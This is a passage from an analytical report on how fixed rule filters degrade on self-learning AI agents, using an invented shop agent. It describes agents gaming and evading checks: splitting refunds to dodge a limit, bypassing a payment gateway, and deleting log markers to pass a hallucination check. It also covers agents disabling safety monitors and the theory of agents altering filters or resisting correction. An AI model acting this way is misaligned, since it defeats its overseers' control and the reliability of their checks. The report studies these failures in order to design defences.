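These results are evidence against using a word list to filter training data, but they are weaker evidence against using one to filter outputs. Dang's student has learned to delete, but a rule that holds every call to a deletion tool for a person's approval would stop it as reliably as before. This kind of transfer mainly raises h(t), the amount of harm the agent attempts. It lowers coverage only if the new behaviour takes forms that the list doesn't describe. The shop has no rule against deleting customer accounts, so its filter would not stop an agent that acquired this habit.

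Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of training with adapters. It was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one run, a student trained and tested under the same instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. The rate fell to 19.9% when the test used different instructions and to 12.9% when it used none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although it can also occur between different models when the training questions are broad.

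These limits are less reassuring for a self-modifying system than they first seem. Agents that change their own weights usually do so through adapters. They tend to keep the same standing instructions from day to day, and an agent that trains on its own output is both teacher and student. Through such training, a tendency that began as a note in memory could conceivably move into the weights and remain there after staff delete the note.

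Scores can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own strings of syllables or numbers, scored by a judge model that had a favourite animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of models, traits and settings, the student's preference moved towards that animal. The shifts were tiny and seldom changed which animal the student named, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

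### How fast coverage could fall

None of these studies gives a rate at which a word list loses coverage in a self-modifying agent. An illustration with invented numbers at least shows the shape of the problem. Suppose a list starts with 95% coverage and every update costs it 2% of its current value:

c(t) = 0.95 × 0.98ᵗ

After 35 updates, coverage is about 47%, so the filter misses about 53 in every 100 harmful outputs, up from 5. An agent that updates daily reaches this point in five weeks, and one that updates monthly reaches it in almost three years, unless somebody replaces outdated entries in the meantime.

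A smooth curve like this suits undirected drift, where many small changes add up. Selection would more likely produce steps. Coverage stays level while the agent has no unlisted wording that pays. Once it happens on one, each round of training makes that wording more common, and coverage drops quickly until the new wording dominates. Suppose a list blocks every false claim except those in one new wording, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of them, and each update doubles the odds of that wording against all the others:

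| Updates | Coverage under steady 2% loss | Coverage under selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 78% | 49% |
| 15 | 70% | 3% |
| 35 | 47% | almost 0% |

After five updates, the list under selection still looks better than the other. Adding the new wording to the list would restore coverage immediately, but only until the agent found another.

Rule 1 is more vulnerable to these changes than a one-word rule, because it misses a claim if either "guaranteed" or "cure" is absent. If each word becomes 2% less common in false claims with every update, and the two vary independently, coverage falls by about 4% each time. It would drop from the 80% assumed earlier for this rule to about 19% after 35 updates.

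Each mechanism could cause this. The shop's suppliers might replace "cures" with "clears" in their product sheets, and the agent would copy them. Customers might reward "your eczema is gone for good" after rule 1 has removed competing phrases. Or the staff might train the agent on old conversations that passed rule 1, and so teach it to overclaim without using any listed word.

### Keeping the filter out of the training signal

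Developers can reasonably reply to the argument from selection that if the filter's verdicts never enter the reward, nothing in training favours unlisted wording. Kim and Choi provide indirect support for this. They split the judge's score into a part shared by two judges with different favourite animals and a part on which the judges differed, then trained the student model on the shared part alone. The student's behaviour changed as much overall as before, but it no longer picked up the judge's preference for its animal. They ran this test on only two of their combinations and used no filter, but the result fits the general principle that training pushes a model only where the reward differs.

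Separating the filter from training takes more than switching off a penalty, because a blocked reply in the shop earns no stars even if nobody meant the block as a punishment. The staff could delete all blocked conversations from the training data, but the false claims that got through would keep their five stars, so training would still favour them over the blocked ones. To make the filter neutral, the staff would have to give each blocked claim the rating it might have earned, which would reward the agent for making it. A better approach is to have someone score replies for truth without consulting the list. False claims would then score poorly however they were worded, and the list would remain a separate check that the agent hadn't been trained to evade. The agent may still learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

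The reply also does not address undirected drift. The translation programs of Lee and colleagues had no filter to avoid, and their English deteriorated anyway. Rewarding plausible English raised the score for the English from 12.38 to 21.63, and also rewarding a match with a picture of the scene raised it to as much as 26.24, close to where it had started. Both rewards matter, because fluent text can still mean the wrong thing. In the paper's example, a program rewarded only for fluency might use "democracy is a political system" as its message for two elephants and a lion. Freezing the weights is another option. In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues found little structural or semantic drift in speakers that kept their original language model and learned only to choose among its sentences, although it was one of these speakers that used "tree" to mean the ground.

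Such constraints may limit performance. Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward, so a company seeking the highest scores has a reason to relax it. They have not yet tested this result in experiments, and it concerns the highest reward any model could reach, which a real training run may never approach. In the translation experiment, the constraints also improved the German score, from 24.51 to about 28.

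## When the system learns new procedures and tools

Rule 1 depends on the agent's wording, and Rules 2 and 3 depend on which tools it calls, with what arguments and in what order. A script or note that the agent saves tonight can change all of this by tomorrow without any training. The actions the staff had in mind may then no longer take the form the rules describe.

### Old actions under a new name

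Suppose the shop's agent writes a script called "settle complaint" that takes an order number, looks up what the customer paid, sends an apology and refunds the money. When the agent calls the script, the filter receives an unfamiliar tool name and an order number. Rule 2 checks the amount in a refund call, so it misses this call, which has a different name and contains no amount. Rule 3 fails similarly if one script reads a customer record and emails it, because the trace then contains one event and the rule needs two.

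The staff can't list such scripts in advance, because any of the 2.56 million four-call sequences that the shop's 40 tools allow could become a single tool, under any name. Whoever adds such a script to an allowlist has to read its code, because its name doesn't show that it ignores the 200-euro limit.

Whether rule 2 still works depends on how the script pays the refund. If it calls the shop's ordinary refund tool through the gateway, the filter receives that call, including the amount, and the rule works as before. If the script instead contacts the payment provider directly from the machine it runs on, the filter never receives a refund call. A rule about money is therefore safest when enforced at the payment itself, because every route includes that step. Rule 3 is harder to place, because customer data can reach the agent through many tools and through its own memory.

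### A permitted route to a blocked result

The agent can also bypass rule 2 with the ordinary refund tool. A customer returns an order worth 540 euros, rule 2 holds the refund, and the person who approves refunds is away until Monday. The customer leaves a two-star rating. Another 540-euro order comes back in three parcels on different days, and the agent refunds 180 euros for each. This customer leaves a five-star rating, and the agent saves a note: "refund large orders in parts". The following week it follows the note and splits the refund for a single parcel, which bypasses rule 2.

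The refunds for the three parcels were reasonable, and nobody set out to evade the rule. Rule 2 never added refunds together, so the gap existed before the agent learned to split them, but learning changes how often the agent uses it. Suppose that 20 times a month the agent tries to refund more than 200 euros without approval. If it splits one of those refunds, rule 2 holds the other 19 and its coverage is 95%. If it splits 18, coverage falls to 10%. The staff see held refunds fall from 19 to 2 a month, which looks like an improvement.

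The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. His example is an AI that aims to make people happy and, as it becomes more capable, plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the drugs they can name, and it plans to research a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug. After each patch, the AI's best remaining plan closely resembles the forbidden one. The argument has three premises, some of which fit the shop's agent better than others.

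*The system still favours the blocked result.* It must be searching for ways to serve some purpose, so that it can find another when one is blocked. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the system probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly on the system's objective. An outside filter does not change that objective. The search need not involve planning, because an agent that keeps whichever notes earn good ratings is also searching. In the shop, customers give more stars for quick refunds whether or not rule 2 holds the large ones.

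This premise does not always hold. If the staff scored the agent on whether each refund followed the policy, the agent would get no credit for splitting a refund. If approval took two minutes, the nearest unblocked strategy might be to ask for it, which would be harmless.

*There are too many similar options for people to describe them all.* Arbital contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square does the same job. Rule 2 lies somewhere between the game and the real world. The staff could replace it with a limit on each customer's total refunds over 30 days, which would stop the splitting, but the agent could still give money away through vouchers, discounts, free replacements or a second account for the same customer. A shop could limit each of these because the list is short. There are too many ways of implying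 that a cream cures eczema for anyone to list them.

*People cannot state exactly what they want.* Winning at chess can be defined exactly, so the makers of a chess program don't need to patch how it evaluates positions. The rule "No customer receives more than 200 euros without approval" is nearly exact, but "Treat customers fairly and don't waste money" is vague, and a patch that prevents one kind of waste still allows the others.

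The argument is therefore strong for rules about language and open-ended computer use, but weaker for a rule about a resource that leaves through a few known channels. The evidence for it is also limited. Yudkowsky cites companies that respond to a new law by doing whatever barely complies. A closer example is Skaf and colleagues' models, which stopped producing penalised strings but kept the reasoning behind them. Neither example shows how often a filtered agent would find a harmful alternative.

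A commenter on the Arbital article accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it would matter, because a system built to "maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions" seemed too obviously doomed for sensible people to build. Yudkowsky replied that he and the commenter probably disagreed about whether advanced agents would end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Today's agents are not pure maximisers, but an agent that learns from ratings and is constrained by a list of prohibitions is uncomfortably close to the design the commenter dismissed.

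### Procedures that outlast their conditions

A tool can also cause harm when an agent uses it for a job that merely resembles the one it was made for. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to remove personal details from a customer database with columns for names and phone numbers. The agent wrote a tool that looked for a fixed list of column names. Later it received instructions to quickly de-identify a table of medical data for a commercial team. It reused the tool, which removed the obvious identifiers but left details such as age and postal code that someone could use to identify the patients.

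That tool was itself a small fixed filter. It applied the same list both times, but the list suited only the first table. If the shop's agent used the tool before sending data to a marketing firm, rule 3 would still hold the file for approval. But the agent would describe the file as de-identified, so the person reviewing it might well approve it.

In another case from the study, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, as the user had asked. The agent then chose the same tool to update one settings file in a live system, where the tool would have deleted every other file in the folder.

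To measure how common such failures are, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, while the second was similar but had a security risk. In one pair, the first task called for a script to unpack archives, and the second involved an archive containing a file whose path led outside the chosen folder, so unpacking it could overwrite a system file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely (range 56% to 76%). The tool itself was flawed in slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Because the researchers built each pair around a known type of vulnerability, 65.5% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday work.

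Agents also collect tools from elsewhere. The same researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked six models to package them as tools. The highest refusal rate among the models was only 7.28%.

Stored experience causes a similar problem without any new code. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. They read the cases where a retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Between 30% and 61% of these cases, depending on the model and test, involved a step that was fine in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something in a home. Most of the others involved generic instructions for completing a task. In the rest,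 the experience had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, so it could finish harmful tasks that it had previously failed to carry out properly.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cause as an agent keeping a strategy but leaving out the conditions that made it appropriate. Leaving out detail makes a note useful, but it can also make the note apply to more cases. For example, "refund each parcel when it comes back, if the order arrived in several parcels" might become "refund large orders in parts". Chen and colleagues point out that a good result is evidence that an update is useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to use the update more widely. Many agents don't make this distinction. An action rule can't supply the missing condition because it tests only the call, which may look the same whether or not the condition is met.

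### How agents changed after ordinary work

Shao and colleagues also tested whether learning makes an agent more willing to do harm. They measured the agents' own behaviour with no outside filter in place, so their figures show how much harmful material a filter would have to deal with, not how well any filter works.

The clearest result comes from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and condensed its experience into written strategies, with no change to its weights. Researchers gave it 160 requests for malicious code before and after this process. Its refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from 1 request to 33. The remaining quarter of the later responses counted as neither, presumably because the code was incomplete or useless. Meanwhile, the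 share of software problems the agent could solve rose from 46% to 60%, so a company that tracked only performance would have seen an improvement.

Adding memories made the prompt much longer, and length alone might have weakened the refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their own agents by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks without the experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models in this comparison showed the same pattern on browser tasks, so the content of the experience appears to cause most of the increase in harmful behaviour.

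A second experiment by Shao and colleagues closely resembles the shop example. In 40 test cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they gave seven models a memory of past cases with customers' ratings, then a new request. In one case, the memory showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. On average, the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases with the memory and in none without it. The models differed widely. In the run that people also checked, the automatic judge rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses unsafe, compared with 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

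The researchers wrote these histories and made them very lopsided, so the result shows the effect of a skewed memory but is little evidence of how often memories become skewed. To find out whether a memory could become skewed on its own, they let a service agent build its memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe at first, but its safety collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten requests per test is a coarse measure, but the change was abrupt, and a check at round 50 would have given no warning.

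Rule 2 would catch hardly any of this behaviour, because most customers who ask about the exchange policy have spent less than 200 euros, and the rule lets the agent refund them.

Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. An automatic optimiser started with a workflow that had a single step, writing an answer, and searched over 20 rounds for workflows that solved more programming exercises. The best workflow wrote three answers and picked one. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On the malicious requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The step that picked an answer tended to choose the most complete one. When the request was for software to send spam, it chose the version that contacted a control server over two that only simulated doing so.

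Simple arithmetic suggests why nobody would notice anything wrong with this workflow. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the whole workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is close to the observed 5.6%. Real refusals depend on the request, so the attempts aren't independent and the match is partly luck. Even so, a step that selects answers over refusals can remove most refusals without containing anything harmful.

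Training on programming tasks that the models wrote themselves also weakened refusals. One 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 31.3% of the malicious requests to refusing 0.6%, although its training tasks contained nothing harmful. In the runs that the researchers tracked over time, this kind of decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the service agent.

The study tested simple remedies, mostly extra instructions. These included an instruction for the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and one for the last step of the workflow to avoid unsafe answers.

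| | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent: harmful completions | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful completions | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instruction about memories also reduced unsafe decisions in the 40 rating cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, without hurting the coding agent's performance on its software problems. All these remedies helped, but none fully restored the agents' original level of safety. A warning about unsafe code helped more, raising one model's refusals of the malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed a security scan before storage and a second check before reuse, but did not test either.

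### Results on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the customer-service cases, ten of the eleven were unsafe 90% to 100% of the time with a skewed memory, compared with 0% to 10% without one. When also reminded to be careful, those ten were still unsafe 70% to 100% of the time. The report uses the same design and number of cases as Shao and colleagues, so it extends their finding to newer models but doesn't test it by an independent method.

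Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any of the four fields. In Shao and colleagues' earlier run, its predecessor was unsafe in all ten service cases, which suggests that developers can train a model to avoid this failure. The improvement did not carry over to other kinds of learning. Sonnet 4.5 reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests, harmless experience raised its rate of harmful browser tasks from 17% to 23%.

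Unsafe tool reuse ranged from 24% to 56% across the eleven models, averaging about 43%. That is lower than the older models' 65.5%, but still high. Reminders had mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 56% to 16%, but Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%. With 25 cases per model, Kimi K2's increase amounts to three cases and could be chance.

In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a different set of tests, the rate of unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the developers removed the memory that earlier interactions had shaped. The problem also appeared when they used a more realistic memory system.

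Zhao and colleagues found that letting agents remember their refusals as well as their successes reduced unsafe behaviour but also made them refuse harmless requests. An agent that keeps only what improves its ratings may not retain memories of refusals. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection for task performance gradually discards memories that matter for safety, leaving later versions of the agent with no record that a constraint existed.

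### How much more harm passes an unchanged filter

The harm that gets out is still the harm the agent produces multiplied by the filter's miss rate, so weaker refusals increase it even if the filter works as well as before. Take the coding agent's figures and add an imaginary filter that misses 5% of harmful completions:

before learning: 0.6% × 5% = 0.03%

after learning: 20.6% × 5% = 1.03%

After the update, the number of harmful completions that pass the filter rises from 30 to 1,030 per 100,000 harmful requests, about a 34-fold increase, even though coverage stays at 95%. The ratio is rough because the first figure rests on a single harmful completion among 160 requests, and a second would have roughly halved it. The increase itself is much more certain than its size. To keep harmful completions that pass the filter at 0.03% of requests, coverage would have to rise to about 99.85%.

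The calculation assumes that the change in the agent does not affect how likely the filter is to miss a harmful completion. For this to hold, the new harmful completions must resemble the old ones in the features the rules test. We have reasons to expect errors in both directions.

The filter's miss rate could fall. An agent that refuses nearly all harmful requests probably fails mainly on disguised or unusual ones, and the filter may also struggle to recognise the resulting text. Once the agent also complies with blunt requests, more of its harmful output may contain the listed words and patterns. The filter might then miss only 1% of harmful outputs, compared with 5% earlier, when there were far fewer of them.

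It could also rise, because the update that weakens refusals may also give the agent new ways to act. The coding agent's strategies emerged as its programming skills improved, and the shop's agent learned to split refunds while learning to give more of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* claims that a fixed threshold for rejecting bad stored memories becomes unstable as an agent's memories shift. Changes in the agent don't alter a word rule's verdict on a given text, but they can change the rule's miss rate.

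The table shows how much the assumption matters if the agent completes 20.6% of harmful requests.

| Filter's miss rate after the update | Harmful requests that end in harm outside |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 1.03% |
| 20% | 4.12% |
| 50% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 20.6% |

Even if the miss rate fell from 5% to 1%, the filter would let through about seven times as much harm as before the update. To let through no more than before, its miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 34 without anyone changing a rule. That could happen only if nearly all the new harm were of a kind the list already described.

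The filter's log can help staff tell these cases apart. With a constant 5% miss rate, blocks would rise from 0.57% to 19.57% of harmful requests, and somebody would probably ask why. Blocks would not rise like this if the agent had moved to actions that no rule describes. In the refund example, the number of blocks fell while the shop paid out more money without approval.

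## Whether the system can alter or switch off its own filter

The estimates so far apply only if the rules stay as the staff wrote them. Whether the agent can change them depends on where the staff keep them and what the agent has permission to edit. If the agent can edit the filter, any update may alter it, so the filter needs a subscript, Fₜ, like the agent's other parts.

### Four places for one rule

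The shop could keep rule 2, which holds refunds above 200 euros until a person approves them, in any of four places.

If the rule is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, no program checks whether the agent follows it. Only the model's tendency to obey instructions prevents a large refund, so every kind of update can weaken the rule. Training can change that tendency, memories of happy customers can outweigh the instruction, and a new workflow can pass the refund to a second agent whose prompt omits the rule. Similar instructions restored only part of the safety that Shao and colleagues' agents had lost.

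A separate program may check each refund but read the refund limit from a settings file that the agent can edit. Retraining the model then does not change the verdict on a given refund, but one edit to the file can. Suppose the staff ask the agent to clear a backlog of complaints. It finds that the limit has held up a series of refunds, so it raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, which clears the backlog. The program still runs without a fault, but it now applies the wrong limit.

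If the check is in code the agent can edit, the agent can change the logic as well as the limit. When it rewrites the refund tool for a new payment provider, it may leave out the check or run it after sending the money. Staff could miss this more easily than an edited limit, because the settings file still shows a limit of 200.

The filter can run in a separate process that the agent has no permission to change. The refund request then goes to a gateway that runs under another account, and the agent cannot edit the gateway's rules or code, or stop it. Updates to the agent therefore cannot alter the verdict on a given request. They can still change which requests the agent makes and whether those requests go through the gateway, as with the script that contacts the payment provider directly.

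An agent with write access can damage the filter without having any reason to. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the filter by accident. Over a year of daily updates, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

An update that breaks the filter is likely to survive selection. A broken filter blocks less, so the agent completes more tasks and its ratings rise. Only a separate safety condition on updates (cₜ in the earlier notation) could reject such an update.

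### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for such placements since 1972, when *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel working for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. The panel therefore assumed that a malicious user would have legitimate access, which makes a barrier around the machine useless. An agent that writes scripts is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

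The panel recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. Every attempt passes through it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argues that it follows from the first requirement that any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small. In the shop, a refund script with its own key to the payment provider would become part of the filter. The agent wrote that script and can rewrite it, so the filter as a whole fails the second requirement.

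Anderson's example of a failure is the HIS 635, a computer of the time whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and it mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not cover everything. The operating system was not an adequate monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for a complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it. A company's check is similarly incomplete if it filters its agent's ordinary tool calls but lets the agent's scripts use the network freely.

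The four places compare as follows:

| Where the rule is | Every action passes through it | The agent cannot tamper with it | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No, nothing checks | No | No, the model applies the rule |
| Editable file | Possible | No | The program is, but its limit can change |
| Editable code | Until an edit removes the check | No | Only the version people verified |
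| Separate process | If there is no other route | Yes, if the permissions are right | Yes, for a short rule list |

Only the separate process can meet all three requirements. Fixed rules also have an advantage over learned classifiers here, because nobody can completely analyse a model with billions of weights. Formal proofs about a filter generally assume that the second requirement is met.

A second machine is not enough to get the permissions right. The agent may be able to read the gateway's password in a settings file or start a new program without connecting it to the gateway, or it may be assigned to maintain the gateway. Anderson's panel worried that the people and tools that produce security software, including the compiler, could insert a hidden way past the controls. By the same reasoning, a shop whose coding agent maintains the filter has given that agent the right to change it,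 even if the customer-service agent has no such right.

### Programs that defeated their own checks

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The agent changes its tools and workflow, while the language model inside it stays frozen. Each new version takes coding tests, and versions that can still edit code go into an archive kept by an outer program, which chooses from it in later rounds. In 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent worked in an isolated environment and could not edit the outer program.

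In another experiment, the researchers had the system try to fix a fault in its own model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model tended to write text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The researchers wrote a check for this fault. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. The checking functions searched the model's own text for these markers. Any found there meant the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. A version could score up to 2 points, the first for avoiding such imitations and the second for using tools every time it called the model.

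In 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 without tampering with the check, after its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The check could then no longer detect invented tool calls, but the model still made them.

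Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They found that the agent cheated on the check more often when it could see these functions, though they give no figures. Hiding the functions was not enough to prevent cheating, because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced.

The check in this experiment awarded a score and blocked nothing, so it was not a harm filter. The edit also looks like ordinary tidying. It replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, which many programmers would prefer. It is unclear whether the agent understood what it was doing to the check, but the edit would have earned a better score either way.

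Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that discovered rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. The score of H59, one of the first rules it wrote, quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched the rule run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have reached any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. On another occasion, the program wrote a rule that all machine-written rules were bad and should be deleted. That rule happened to be among the first it deleted, which ended the problem.

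This is Lenat's own account, and outsiders could not easily check it. According to LessWrong, a discussion site, the status of the source code was unknown until after his death in 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a remedy like Lenat's, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had turned off or weakened safety monitoring during two internal coding tasks, and that it had no satisfying explanation yet (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The company had also seen several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Those cases would fail Anderson's first requirement even if nobody had altered the monitor.

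### When an agent has a reason to change its constraints

A more capable agent might work out in advance that a change to itself or its filter would serve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse when a perfectly rational agent would make such a change to itself. In one of their models, each action has two parts:

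aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The first part, ǎₜ, acts on the world. The second part sets the agent's next utility function, the measure by which it judges outcomes. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

u(step 1) + γ · u(step 2) + γ² · u(step 3) + …

A steady utility of x per step is therefore worth x / (1 − γ).

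The result depends on how the agent values the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that point. An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also judges by its current utility function but correctly predicts that modifying itself will change how it acts.

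To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the shop's agent gets a utility of 0.6 per step by serving customers well. If it replaced its utility function with one that always returns 1, it would have no reason to serve anyone. Measured by its current utility function, it would then get only 0.1 per step from the next step on.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
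|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The figure of 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the present step and 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for all later steps.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions. For a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to always return 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will also act optimally according to the original utility function. Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues' proof does not need that condition.

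An agent therefore keeps its goals if it judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and how, an assumption Everitt and colleagues leave for later work to relax. Today's agents fit none of the three descriptions closely. An agent that saves notes on whatever earned good ratings, without predicting how those notes will affect its behaviour, is probably closest to the ignorant type.

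Even a perfectly realistic agent has no general reason to leave a filter alone. The theorem covers changes to the agent's utility function, and the shop's filter is part of the world outside that function. Everitt and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about an agent rewarded for winning at chess. Their result shows that the agent would not rewrite its own goal, but does not rule out its tampering with the chess program to get the reward without winning.

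Suppose the shop's agent values satisfied customers, and customers are annoyed when the filter holds their refunds. Without the filter, the agent would earn 0.65 per step instead of 0.6, for a total of 6.5 instead of 6. It therefore has a reason to switch the filter off for as long as it keeps its current goal.

The staff could try to write the filter into the agent's goal, so that the agent loses utility whenever anyone weakens the rules. A realistic agent would then protect the filter, including from the staff. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as the main risk with realistic agents, since they judge every change by their present goal and will oppose changing it even if their designers got it wrong. An agent that valued this month's rule list could have a reason to obstruct next month's. Giving the agent no means of reaching the filter is simpler and makes its reasons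 matter much less.

### What a filter out of reach still depends on

Running the filter in a separate process arguably solves most of this problem. If the agent has no permission to change the rules, then accidents, selection and incentives cannot change them either. But every filter relies on information, some of which may come from the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent never edited the hidden checking functions, but it changed the information they read.

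A filter F(x, τ) gives a verdict from a proposed action x and the trace τ. If the agent's own code writes the trace, what the filter really computes is

F(x, rₜ(τ))

where rₜ stands for the way the agent reports its actions after t updates. F is fixed, but rₜ is not, so the verdict on the same behaviour can change from one day to the next.

The shop's three rules depend on such reports to different degrees. Rule 1 hardly depends on them, because the text it checks is the text the customer receives, provided nothing alters the reply afterwards. Under Rule 2, the agent cannot understate the amount of a refund without paying less, because the payment provider pays out the same number that the filter checks. But if the agent itself fills in the "approved by" field, the filter depends on the agent's own report for the most important point, which is whether the refund was approved.

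Rule 3 is the most exposed because it depends on an earlier event. If the filter detects reads from the log that the agent's tools keep, an update that changes the log's format could cause the filter to miss every read. The agent could then send out customer data without approval. This could happen by accident, and the filter would report no errors.

The remedy is to take each fact from a source that the agent cannot write to:

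| Fact the rule needs | Source the agent controls | Source outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of the refund | The agent's summary | The payment request itself |
| A person's approval | A field the agent fills in | The staff's own approval system |
| An earlier read of a record | The agent's activity log | The database's log |
| Whether a file contains customer data | The agent's description | The file, as far as a program can recognise the data |

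The staff can also set the filter to block when evidence is missing. If the database's log shows 300 reads in a day and the agent's own log shows none, the filter can hold all outgoing data until somebody finds out why. This detects a log that has stopped recording, but it would miss plausible false entries unless the filter compared the logs entry by entry.

Anderson left similar matters outside the reference monitor. His model assumes that the system correctly identifies who is making each request and that nobody can interfere with communications between users and the machine. The first assumption easily fails with agents. If the customer-service agent and the staff's software log in to the gateway under the same account, the gateway cannot distinguish a staff member's approval from one sent by the agent.

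The last row of the table is the hardest to fix because it can't be checked against an outside source. A program can find names and phone numbers in a file, but it may miss a paragraph that describes a customer without naming her. Under Rule 3, a person decides such cases, but a reviewer who trusts a label such as "de-identified" is again relying on the agent's word.

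## Keeping the rules up to date

A filter that the agent cannot edit still misses any harm its rules don't describe, so people have to update the rules. They need permission to edit the filter, which the agent lacks, so their edits can damage the filter as well as repair it.

### From a missed refund to a new rule

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper sees that one customer received three refunds of 180 euros for a single parcel. Turning this discovery into a better rule 2 takes seven steps:

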